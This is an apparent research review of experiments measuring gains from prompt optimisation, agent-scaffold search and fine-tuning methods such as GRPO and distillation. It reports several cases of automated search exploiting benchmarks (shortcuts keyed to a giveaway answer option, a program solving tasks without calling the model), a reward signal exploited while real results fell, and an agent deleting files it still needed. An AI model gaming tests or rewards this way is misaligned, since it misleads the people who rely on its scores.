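GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks with about a sixth of the rollouts. It used most of its rollouts to choose between prompts, and needed only 79 to 737 on the feedback tasks to reach its best result. On GPT-4.1 Mini, it gained an average of 12.2 points. The gains are largest where a page of advice can add something missing from the starting prompt. GRPO clearly won on competition mathematics, where advice presumably helps less. A 20-point gain over a one-line prompt also partly reflects how poor that prompt was.

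Later tests with newer models mostly find smaller gains. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tests six optimisers with eight models on chess puzzles. GEPA had the highest median gain and improved six of the eight models, but the weakest models stayed far behind. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek reasoning model from 85.2% to 90.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Part of that gain came from formatting rules, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which made nearly matching answers match the answer key. In *HALLMARK* (2026), GEPA made Claude Haiku 4.5 better at checking citations, but not as good as frontier models with the default prompt.

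The evidence on whether an optimised prompt carries over to another model is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues reused prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B on GPT-4.1 Mini, without changing them, and still gained 9 points. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3.2 worked best on that model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with handwritten step-by-step prompts on both tests. Someone who upgrades to a new model may therefore have to repeat the optimisation.

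### Whether the gains survive better training

Early results suggested that better models would gain more from prompting. According to Ariel and colleagues' summary of the original 2022 experiments, chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with about 100 billion weights or more and hurt most models with fewer than 10 billion. But training can also build a prompting technique into the weights. A model learns to write out steps without being asked if developers fine-tune it on worked solutions, or if they reward correct answers and it does better when it reasons first. Telling it to think step by step then changes very little.

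Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, looked for this effect in three pairs of older and newer models. They prepared 218 Python tasks, 195 of which yielded usable code from every model, and tried each prompt three times. They tested few-shot prompts, step-by-step prompts, a contrastive prompt that adds scrambled explanations as examples of what not to do, and a prompt that asks for the reasoning in code. The table gives the average number of tasks solved with a plain prompt and the change with each technique.

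| Model | Plain prompt | Few-shot | Step by step | Contrastive | Reasoning in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

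Rudyk and colleagues conclude that newer GPT models gain less from prompting or even do worse with it, perhaps because training has already taught them the techniques, while Qwen models keep gaining. The counts only partly support this. Few-shot prompting helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, but the contrastive prompt helped GPT-4o slightly more. The older Qwen model did worse with examples, so only the newer one gained from them. The Mistral comparison is between a model with 7 billion weights and one with 123 billion, so it tests size as much as training.

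The fall in few-shot gain from 4.3 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to about 1.3 for GPT-4o may not be real either. Khojah and colleagues had already run GPT-4o with the same two prompts, and their results on the same 195 tasks give a gain of 3.9 points. The two GPT-4o results therefore differ by about 2.6 points, almost as much as the 3-point fall between the models. All six models also date from 2024 or earlier.

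*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) describes a "prompting inversion", in which a prompt that helps one model stops helping its successor. Khan gave OpenAI models school word problems alone, with a request to think step by step, or with strict rules that included a ban on outside common sense. On 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 88%, 93% and 97%, respectively. On all 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 94.0%, 96.4% and 94.0%. In one case, the rules led GPT-5 to read "two times older" as an instruction to add twice the age, which gave the wrong answer.

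This evidence is weak because Khan ran each prompt only once, and the strict rules' advantage on GPT-4o was just four problems. It's also unclear what Khan tested as GPT-5, since the version label is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released the model. Even if the results are right, the inversion applies only to the strict rules, as plain chain-of-thought still cut GPT-5's errors from 79 to 48.

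In 2025, Lennart Meincke and colleagues reported in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* that chain-of-thought prompting helps models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but does next to nothing for reasoning models (as Ariel and colleagues summarise it). Preet and colleagues also found little effect in four open models with reasoning switched on, where none of the prompts that had added about 4 points elsewhere changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points. Switching reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

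### Two meanings of a direct answer

Each of these gains is the difference between a score with the technique and a score without it. For chain-of-thought, the score without it should come from a model that answers directly. But most researchers only ask for a direct answer, which doesn't prevent the model from writing out its reasoning anyway. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 had left the model free to do so.

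The researchers therefore measured each gain against two baselines. For the requested baseline, the prompt told the model to give only its final answer. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after 16 more tokens, which left no room for intermediate steps. They ran 29 open models on several tests with 24 variants of the prompt, and switched off any built-in reasoning.

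When the prompt asked for only the answer, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of the mathematics questions. About two-thirds of those long answers contained reasoning, and most of the others only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers to school mathematics problems were long. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) independently reported the same behaviour in *Thinking Inertia*. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking mode off, still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. With strict instructions, five models gave only the answer about 40% of the time on such questions, and their accuracy fell by about 15 points.

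The effect on the measured gain can be very large. Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model from Alibaba, was the most accurate of the models that Ariel and colleagues tested on mathematics. On MATH-500, chain-of-thought added 2.7 points to its requested answers and 16.0 points to its forced ones. Some simple algebra accounts for most of the difference. Let C be the accuracy with chain-of-thought, F the accuracy of forced answers and w the share of requested answers that run long. If long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, the requested accuracy is

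R = wC + (1 − w)F,

and the gain over it is

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

Qwen4-Max gave long answers 79% of the time, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the observed 2.7.

So a small gain on a strong model doesn't show that written reasoning has stopped working. The technique still works, but the model already uses it in the baseline. The figure of 2.7 tells a user what the extra instruction is worth, and 16.0 is nearer to what the reasoning itself is worth. (It isn't a pure measure, because starting a model's reply can change its answers in other ways. One Qwen model that rarely showed working scored 36% on requested answers and 51% on forced ones.)

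The choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit more from chain-of-thought, reversing the order in about one pair of models in five. On MATH-500, a model whose direct answers were 10 points more accurate gained about 11 points more from chain-of-thought against the forced baseline, but only 0.3 points more against the requested one. By the first measure, better models gain much more from written steps, an interaction that would make training and prompting reinforce each other. That difference nearly disappears in the second measure because many of the better models were already writing steps. Size is a less reliable guide than accuracy, since larger models gained more in only four of eight model families on the same test against the forced baseline.

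Eight of the open models have a reasoning mode that can be switched on, so the effects of the prompt and the training can be compared within one set of weights. On school mathematics, they averaged 43% with forced answers, 57% with requested answers, 96% with chain-of-thought prompting and 85% with the built-in mode. Most of the built-in mode's shortfall relative to chain-of-thought prompting came from models that often hit the length limit before finishing. The prompt and the mode seem to be two ways of getting the same improvement. None of these experiments measured a model before and after the training that taught it to reason, which would show how much of the prompt's effect the training took over.

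That measurement is getting harder for outside researchers to make. Three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their current flagship models, so the usual experiment on those models will show little gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

### Combining prompting techniques

Khojah and colleagues tested every combination of five prompting techniques to see whether their gains add up. The techniques were few-shot examples, chain-of-thought, a persona (a careful software developer), a list of available packages, and the function's signature (the line that names the function and its inputs). This gave 32 prompts for each of 221 Python tasks, and they ran each prompt three times on each of three models.

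GPT-4o scored highest with the signature and examples together, at 57.5%, and lowest with chain-of-thought alone, at 47.1%. Using all five techniques did worse than using just those two. The plain prompt scored 47.5% and examples alone scored 51.7%, so examples added 4.2 points and chain-of-thought subtracted 0.4. If these effects added up, using both with the signature would gain 3.8 points over the signature alone, but the actual gain was 0.1. Near 50%, the same calculation in logits predicts a gain of about 3.7 points, so the shortfall isn't an artefact of using percentage points.

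This is probably because the signature and the examples carry much of the same information. Both specify the function's inputs and expected outputs, so once the model has one, the other adds little. Such overlap also limits optimisers. In *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026), automatically chosen examples greatly improved some small models at sorting incoming questions, but further refinement with the optimiser GEPA didn't produce the best score for any of the seven models.

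One technique can also cancel the gain from another. When Ariel and colleagues put five examples that gave only the answer before school mathematics questions, accuracy fell by 5.7 points compared with the requested baseline and rose by 2.9 points compared with the forced baseline. The models imitated the examples' short answers, and the share of long answers fell from 44% to 4%. The examples themselves helped a little, but they also stopped the models from writing out their reasoning, which had helped more.

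## Experiments that change only the scaffold

Most prompt experiments involve a single call to the model. In an agent, the scaffold also controls everything that happens between calls. A researcher can keep the same model, rewrite the scaffold and count how many more tasks the agent completes.

### One turn of the agent loop

Each turn of an agent loop like Codex's has five steps, and a problem at any of them can make the agent fail a task the model is capable of completing.

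1. The scaffold assembles the context. Agents often spend their first few turns finding out which files and programs they have. A scaffold can look these up in advance and put them in the first prompt.
2. The scaffold calls the model and reads its reply. If the model writes a tool call in an unexpected format, a strict scaffold may mistake it for an answer, while a more tolerant one still carries it out.
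3. The scaffold runs the tool. The number of tools on offer ranges from none in the coding agent Aider to 35 in SWE-agent, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code.
4. The scaffold returns the result or the error message to the model. It often has to shorten a long result, and may cut the part that the model needs.
5. The scaffold decides whether to continue. Agents sometimes repeat a failed action, stop too soon, or keep checking finished work until they run out of turns. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, counts repeated pairs of action and result to detect when the agent is stuck, as *Mingbird* (2026) describes.

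Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, give an example of a failure at the fourth step. One question described a television episode from the 1980s and asked what it was called. The plot involved a smuggler who had diplomatic immunity and a hero who helped to catch him. The scaffold's search tool returned the first 512 words of each document. The title, "Illusion", was deep inside a fan blog that opened with a different production. The blog came up at least 25 times in each of three attempts, but the agent never opened it, reached its limit of 32 turns and guessed. A revised scaffold added the best-matching passage to each search result. The title then appeared in the first search, and all three attempts succeeded with the same model. (The revision also changed the prompt and other parts of the search, so the passage may not deserve all the credit.)

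### Meta-Harness

People usually find fixes like this by reading an agent's logs. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave the job to another agent. Their system needs a few existing scaffolds, a set of search tasks and a way to score the results. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the existing scaffolds on the search tasks, and save each one's code, scores and traces in a folder. A trace is the full record of a run, including prompts, tool calls and outputs.
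2. Have a coding agent look through the folders for the causes of failures and write new scaffolds. Lee and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6.
3. Discard any new scaffold that fails a quick check of whether its code runs.
4. Test the others on the search tasks, save the results in the same way and go back to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, typically about 20, keep the scaffolds that no other beats on both accuracy and length of context.

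The traces seem to matter most. In a text-classification experiment by Lee and colleagues, when the coding agent could see only the earlier code and scores, its scaffolds had a median accuracy of 34.6% on the search tasks, and the best reached 41.3%. With written summaries of the runs added, the median was 34.9% and the best 38.7%. With full traces, the median was 50.0% and the best 56.7%, so even the median was higher than the best score from either of the other set-ups. On separate test questions, the selected scaffold scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best handmade one, and used less than a quarter as much context.

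For mathematics, the search produced a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems and adds them to the prompt. It raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models. Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, but they had used one of them to choose the scaffold. Without that model, the average gain was about 5.1 points. Ordinary keyword look-up gained 3.4 points, so the more elaborate scaffold improved on it by 1.3 points.

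The third test was TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The search started from two open scaffolds, the stronger of which was Terminus-KIRA.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.0% | 27.5% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 33.7% |
| Best handmade scaffold that Meta-Harness beat | 75.3% (Capy) | 35.5% (Goose) |
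| Meta-Harness | 76.4% | 37.6% |
| ForgeCode | 81.8% | not listed |

The margins are small. With Opus 4.6, the gain over Terminus-KIRA is about one and a half tasks out of 89. ForgeCode still scored higher, although Lee and colleagues could not reproduce its result from the public code.

The winning change ran one command before the first model call and added a list of the available files, programming languages and package managers to the prompt. It took about 80 lines of code. Six earlier candidates had all done worse than the starting scaffold. The first two lost 5.6 and 6.7 points, apparently because a new instruction to clean up led the agent to delete things it still needed. In the round after the winning one, the coding agent combined the list with an earlier fix, reasoning that the two addressed independent problems and would together gain another 1 to 3 points, but the list alone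 remained the best candidate. *HarnessCompass* (2026) lists this kind of interference between components as one of the main limits of automatic scaffold search.

### Overfitting and extra attempts

Meta-Harness searched and tested on the same 89 terminal tasks, so some of its changes may suit only those tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with a similar search method, AHE, on a corrected version of the benchmark. They searched on 45 tasks, chose a scaffold using 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. The original and new scaffolds both averaged 63.2% across three models.

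Scaffold search also attempts each task many times, which raises the score even if the scaffold never changes. Wang and colleagues therefore compared methods with the same budget of five attempts. When the agents could not see the benchmark's tests, letting the model choose the best of five ordinary attempts raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while scaffold search lowered it to 67.4%. When they could see the tests, at least one of five ordinary attempts succeeded on 82.0% of tasks, compared with 79.0% for scaffold search and 87.1% for revising the solution after each failure.

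The gains were much larger on unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover each game's rules and goal. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could rewrite the scaffold during play, and GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote themselves tools, such as one that compares successive frames. Wang and colleagues suggest that scaffolds help less on terminal tasks because most of those tasks need little more than a command line. Each game scaffold was adapted to a single game, though, and a better model may need less help. An existing scaffold that rewrites only its memory reportedly achieved perfect scores on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5.

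Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split the gains from scaffold search into three parts. They measured the contribution of extra computation by giving the original scaffold as much inference as the new one. They then disabled any benchmark-specific shortcuts they could find in the new scaffold, which gave a minimum for overfitting. The remainder was the most that general improvement could have contributed. In the 21 cases with a clear gain on the search tasks, overfitting accounted for at least 54% of the gain on average, extra computation for 14%, and general improvement for at most 32%.

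Some of the shortcuts were obvious. In a multiple-choice mathematics test, 21 of the 35 search questions included the option that a stronger result could be proven, and that option was correct every time. All three search methods found this pattern and built it into their scaffolds. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, Meta-Harness produced a 503-line program that completed every search task without calling the model.

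Testing a scaffold on separate questions does not expose a shortcut that also works on those questions. One small model with a Meta-Harness scaffold correctly answered all 53 test questions that had the giveaway option, but only 22 of the other 71. On SWE-bench Verified, Ding and colleagues found few shortcuts, but of the five scaffolds that had improved on the tasks used in the search, two did worse than the original scaffolds on separate tasks.

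### Diminishing returns from better starting scaffolds

HarnessOpt-Bench keeps its test tasks hidden until the search is over. Ursekar and colleagues had five models act as optimisers, rewriting scaffolds for four benchmarks: OfficeQA (questions about business documents), BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection of documents), Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GAIA (questions for a general assistant). Each optimiser worked inside three coding agents and repeated every search three times, for a total of 180 runs. The optimiser could read full traces from one set of tasks, but was given only an average score from a separate validation set.

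The benchmark measures success by normalised gain. With scores between 0 and 1,

normalised gain = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

This is the share of the starting scaffold's failures that the new scaffold removes. For example, raising the success rate from 0.40 to 0.55 gives 0.15/0.60, or 0.25.

On GAIA and Terminal-Bench, the optimisers also started from better scaffolds. Each row of the table averages 45 runs, and the last column converts the normalised gain back into percentage points.

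| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | Starting score | Normalised gain | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Non-working stub | 0% | 0.310 | 31.0 |
| GAIA | OpenCode, a coding agent | 47.5% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| GAIA | Working research agent | 59.6% | 0.023 | 0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Non-working stub | 0% | 0.309 | 30.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Simple command loop | 24.1% | 0.132 | 10.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 38.0% | 0.019 | 1.2 |

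A better starting scaffold leaves fewer failures to fix, but normalised gain accounts for this and still falls by more than 90% on both benchmarks. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, hypothesises a similar pattern, in which an agent can do nothing without a loop and a tool, a few basic parts then raise success quickly, and further scaffold work mainly improves safety and convenience.

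The smallest gains don't prove that those scaffolds were close to the best possible. On Terminal-Bench, the optimisers started from a slow version of OpenCode that ran out of time on 45 of 111 trials, and they gained 1.2 points on average. The standard version scored 60.7% with the same model, 22.7 points more than the starting version.

Optimisers that started from simple scaffolds didn't always catch up with existing scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench, the best combination of optimiser and coding agent averaged about 45%, well below the standard OpenCode. The best combination on GAIA also fell short of the best existing scaffold. On OfficeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, the best combinations beat existing scaffolds by about 5 points.

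Validation scores were too optimistic. In 115 of the 162 runs with validation scores, the final scaffold scored lower on the hidden test than the best validation score from the search. Ursekar and colleagues can't tell whether the optimisers overfitted or the test tasks were harder, but chance alone would produce some of the drop. If ten scaffolds each had a 50% chance of solving each of 66 validation tasks, the highest score would average nearly 60%, but the scaffold that achieved it would average about 50% on new tasks. Even so, Ding and colleagues found that choosing scaffolds by validation score instead of search score improved results on separate tasks in 10 of 16 cases and worsened them in 6.

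Scaffolds with larger gains tended to use more tokens per attempt on every benchmark except BrowseComp-Plus. One optimiser ended its search on OfficeQA by raising the number of parallel attempts per question from three to six, one at a time. Some of the improvement credited to better scaffolds in HarnessOpt-Bench therefore comes from extra inference.

### Transfer to other models

Ursekar and colleagues ran every final scaffold on two models that had not been used in the search. The table gives the normalised gain on three benchmarks, averaged over all 15 combinations of optimiser and coding agent.

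| Benchmark | Model in the search | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 0.47 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 0.24 (Grok Build), 0.04 (GPT-5.4 mini) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.30 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 0.01 (Grok Build), 0.10 (GPT-5.4 mini) |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.13 (Grok Build) | 0.03 (GPT-OSS-120B), 0.02 (GPT-5.4 mini) |

Most of the gain from optimising a scaffold disappears when it is used with a new model. GAIA is a poor test of this, because its starting scaffold scored zero with every model, so any working replacement counts as a large gain. The gain probably disappears partly because optimisers write fixes for one model's quirks. One OfficeQA scaffold included code to recover tool calls that the DeepSeek model had written into its ordinary text, which doesn't help a model without this problem. In 24 of 356 tests, the scaffold scored zero because the new model's interface rejected its requests.

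Other scaffolds have transferred better. The look-up scaffold from Meta-Harness helped four unseen models with mathematics, presumably because any model can use a relevant worked solution. *AutoSaddler* (2026), another automatic search method, tuned scaffolds for the assistant benchmark GAIA2 with Claude Opus 4.6. The scaffolds still added 5.6 points when used with Claude Haiku 4.5, not much less than the 5.9 and 7.1 points that two repeat searches gained with Opus. Both models come from the same company, which may have made the transfer easier.

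### Newer models as scaffold writers

Better training can also improve scaffolds by producing models that write better ones. Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive releases from each of two families, Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 and GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, covering November 2025 to July 2026. They kept the benchmark, budget and coding agent the same within each series. The newest release clearly beat the oldest in all six series, and the rank correlation between release order and gain ranged from 0.90 to 1.00.

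These series used the weak starting scaffolds, which leave the most room for improvement. When the starting scaffold was the working research agent on GAIA, Claude Opus 5 still achieved a normalised gain of 0.19 inside Claude Code, but GPT-5.6 Terra made the scaffold slightly worse in all three coding agents. So a better optimiser can sometimes improve a working scaffold that a weaker one damages. It is unknown whether successive releases get better at improving working scaffolds as steadily as they do with weak ones.

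### Comparisons of ready-made scaffolds

Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex than most researchers put into a scaffold. METR, a group that tests AI abilities, compares these products with its usual scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). ReAct is a simple loop, while Triframe has the model propose several actions at each step, rate them and carry out the best. METR measured the time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that an agent completes about half the time.

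Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than METR's own scaffolds. METR resampled its results at random to see how much they depended on chance. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe did better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget hardly changed its result. Both products are designed for users who check in on the work, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply.

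Newer models have produced similar results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on 58 chains of coding tasks. No model scored higher with the Codex, OpenHands or Pi scaffolds than with mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal one. In five of the twelve comparisons, the model scored clearly lower.

When scores are high, a difference of a few points can be a large proportional change in failures. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 7.5 points for Inkling, but only 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 0.9 for GLM-5.3, the two stronger models. Kimi K3 failed 4.0% of tasks in its worst scaffold and 2.3% in its best, a reduction of over 40%. That is about the same proportional effect as for Inkling, whose failures fell by nearly half, from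 15.9% to 8.4%. The scaffold also affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

Older results on SWE-bench Verified suggest that scaffolds matter less for better models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The gap also narrows in logits, from 0.83 to 0.24, so it isn't smaller only because the scores are closer to 100%. However, the scaffolds in the two groups differ, and the second group doesn't include the weakest ones from the first.

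*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) found the opposite on scientific research tasks. MiniMax-M2.7, the weaker model, scored between 56.1% and 58.1% in every scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7's scores varied more. It scored 62.2% in Claude Code and higher in a minimal scaffold. The study's explanation is that an elaborate scaffold can restrict a strong model.

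## Experiments that fine-tune the model

Prompts and scaffolds rely on what the model can already do. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so researchers can compare a model before and after training while keeping everything else the same. Most of the recent experiments use supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, or distillation from a stronger model.

### How the three methods work

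Supervised fine-tuning needs a set of questions with good written answers. For each answer, the training program does the following:

1. It gives the model the question and the answer so far, and records the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the written answer.
2. It calculates the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the answer's tokens. A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6.
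3. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

The result depends heavily on the examples. People who write out solutions often omit their checks and second thoughts, so a model that imitates those solutions may not learn to check its work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) makes this point in describing how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs questions and a checker, but no worked solutions. DeepSeek used GRPO, the method that GEPA's developers later chose as their comparison. It works like this:

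1. The model writes a group of answers to one question (16 in DeepSeek's runs).
2. A program scores each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with the answer key, and in coding it runs tests. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. The training program converts each score into an advantage, which is the score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
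4. It adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and limits how far one update can move the model.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works best on problems that the model already solves sometimes. It also needs a checker that the model can't exploit. When DeepSeek rewarded answers that another model rated as helpful, the reward kept rising while results on programming contests got worse.

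Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a stronger model. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples it collected while building R1. One pass through these examples is 4.3 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained its own base model.

Distillation can't by itself push a model past its teacher, because the loss is lowest when the student assigns the same probabilities as the teacher. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. In that model, supervised fine-tuning strengthens only the strategies in the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that leads to a right answer. Using a checker to discard the teacher's wrong answers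 can raise the limit on distillation a little, because the student then imitates something better than the teacher's average, but the improvement comes from the checker.

Cheng and colleagues also tried both methods on two open models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B. They used 48,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning and 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning improved mathematics in both models, but on many other subjects one model got better and the other got worse, even though they trained on the same data. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemma got worse at everything outside mathematics, probably because the solutions came from a different family of models. Qwen also got worse on many tests, though it scored higher than the reinforcement-learning versions on GPQA-diamond. A fine-tuning gain on one subject is therefore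 a poor substitute for extra pre-training.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone on a base model with 671 billion weights. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 answers per question. First-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, so some of the gain depends on extra inference. Sampling several answers and taking a majority vote still helped after training, raising the score to 86.7%.

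R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 from the same base model in stages:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-diamond | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Code editing (Aider) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 12.2 |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on thousands of examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 6.7 |
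| Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 25.6 |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 44.8 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning and preferences | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 53.3 |

Dev1 is perhaps the most surprising row, because a few thousand examples took the base model most of the way to R1-Zero's score in mathematics. DeepSeek made those examples largely by cleaning up correct answers from R1-Zero. Dev3 did slightly better than Dev2 on AIME, although its reasoning examples were filtered answers from an earlier version of the model. This fits the idea that filtering lets a model slightly outperform the one that generated its training examples, but AIME has only 30 problems and DeepSeek had also added other data.

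The gains from the stages don't simply add up. R1 scored only 1.9 points above R1-Zero on AIME and 4.3 points below it on GPQA-diamond. The later stages mostly improved other skills, such as following instructions and editing code.

Training also changed whether few-shot prompting helps. The technique had one of the larger gains in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, but it consistently made R1 perform worse. DeepSeek advises users to describe the problem directly, without examples.

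### Faster learning and higher ceilings

A change to the training method can help a model learn faster or let it end up at a higher level. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated the two by fitting a curve to each training run:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after C hours of GPU time, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on R. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, the model has made 90% of the gain at three times M and 99% at ten times M, so the last few points take much more compute.

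The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights and a set of 53,000 mathematics problems.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Letting the chips that write answers run without waiting for the chips that update the weights | Faster learning, similar ceiling |
| More precise (32-bit) arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling up from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different loss function (CISPO or GSPO in place of DAPO) | Much higher ceiling |
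| Larger batches of problems | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little difference |

Short experiments can pick the wrong method, because small batches and short answers both look better early on but fall behind later. Khatri and colleagues could still predict long runs from the first half. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run closely matched the results up to 100,000.

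They then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and removed one component at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each test. Most of these runs reached nearly the same ceiling. The 32-bit arithmetic had added nine points to the baseline, but removing it from the full recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model. Going back to the old loss function barely changed the ceiling but slowed learning (B fell from 2.01 to 1.77). The full recipe's fitted ceiling was 0.61, the same as with the arithmetic fix alone.

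The two fixes probably overlap because they address the same problem. The program that generates answers and the program that updates the weights round numbers differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for each token, and the training calculation uses the ratio of the two probabilities. The more precise 32-bit arithmetic reduces the difference, and the new loss function caps the ratio. Adding up the gains from the single-change tests would therefore have overestimated the gain from the combination. The overlap depends on the model, since the 32-bit arithmetic still helped within the full recipe on a larger model.

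The benefit of better pre-training seems to last through reinforcement learning. The larger model in these experiments overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more controlled test. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, gave a 30-billion-weight Qwen model a small, medium or large amount of further pre-training on code, then put all three versions through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better beforehand earned higher rewards afterwards. But Cursor compared final rewards, so these versions may have started ahead and gained no more from reinforcement learning than the others. Evidence that pre-training makes reinforcement learning more effective would have to show larger gains in the versions with more pre-training.

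### New ability or greater reliability

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning adds very little ability and mainly draws out what the model learned in pre-training. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares this to improving a racing car over a season without changing the engine or chassis. Its example is OLMoE, a small open model whose developers raised its average test score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged.

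The usual test of this view is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

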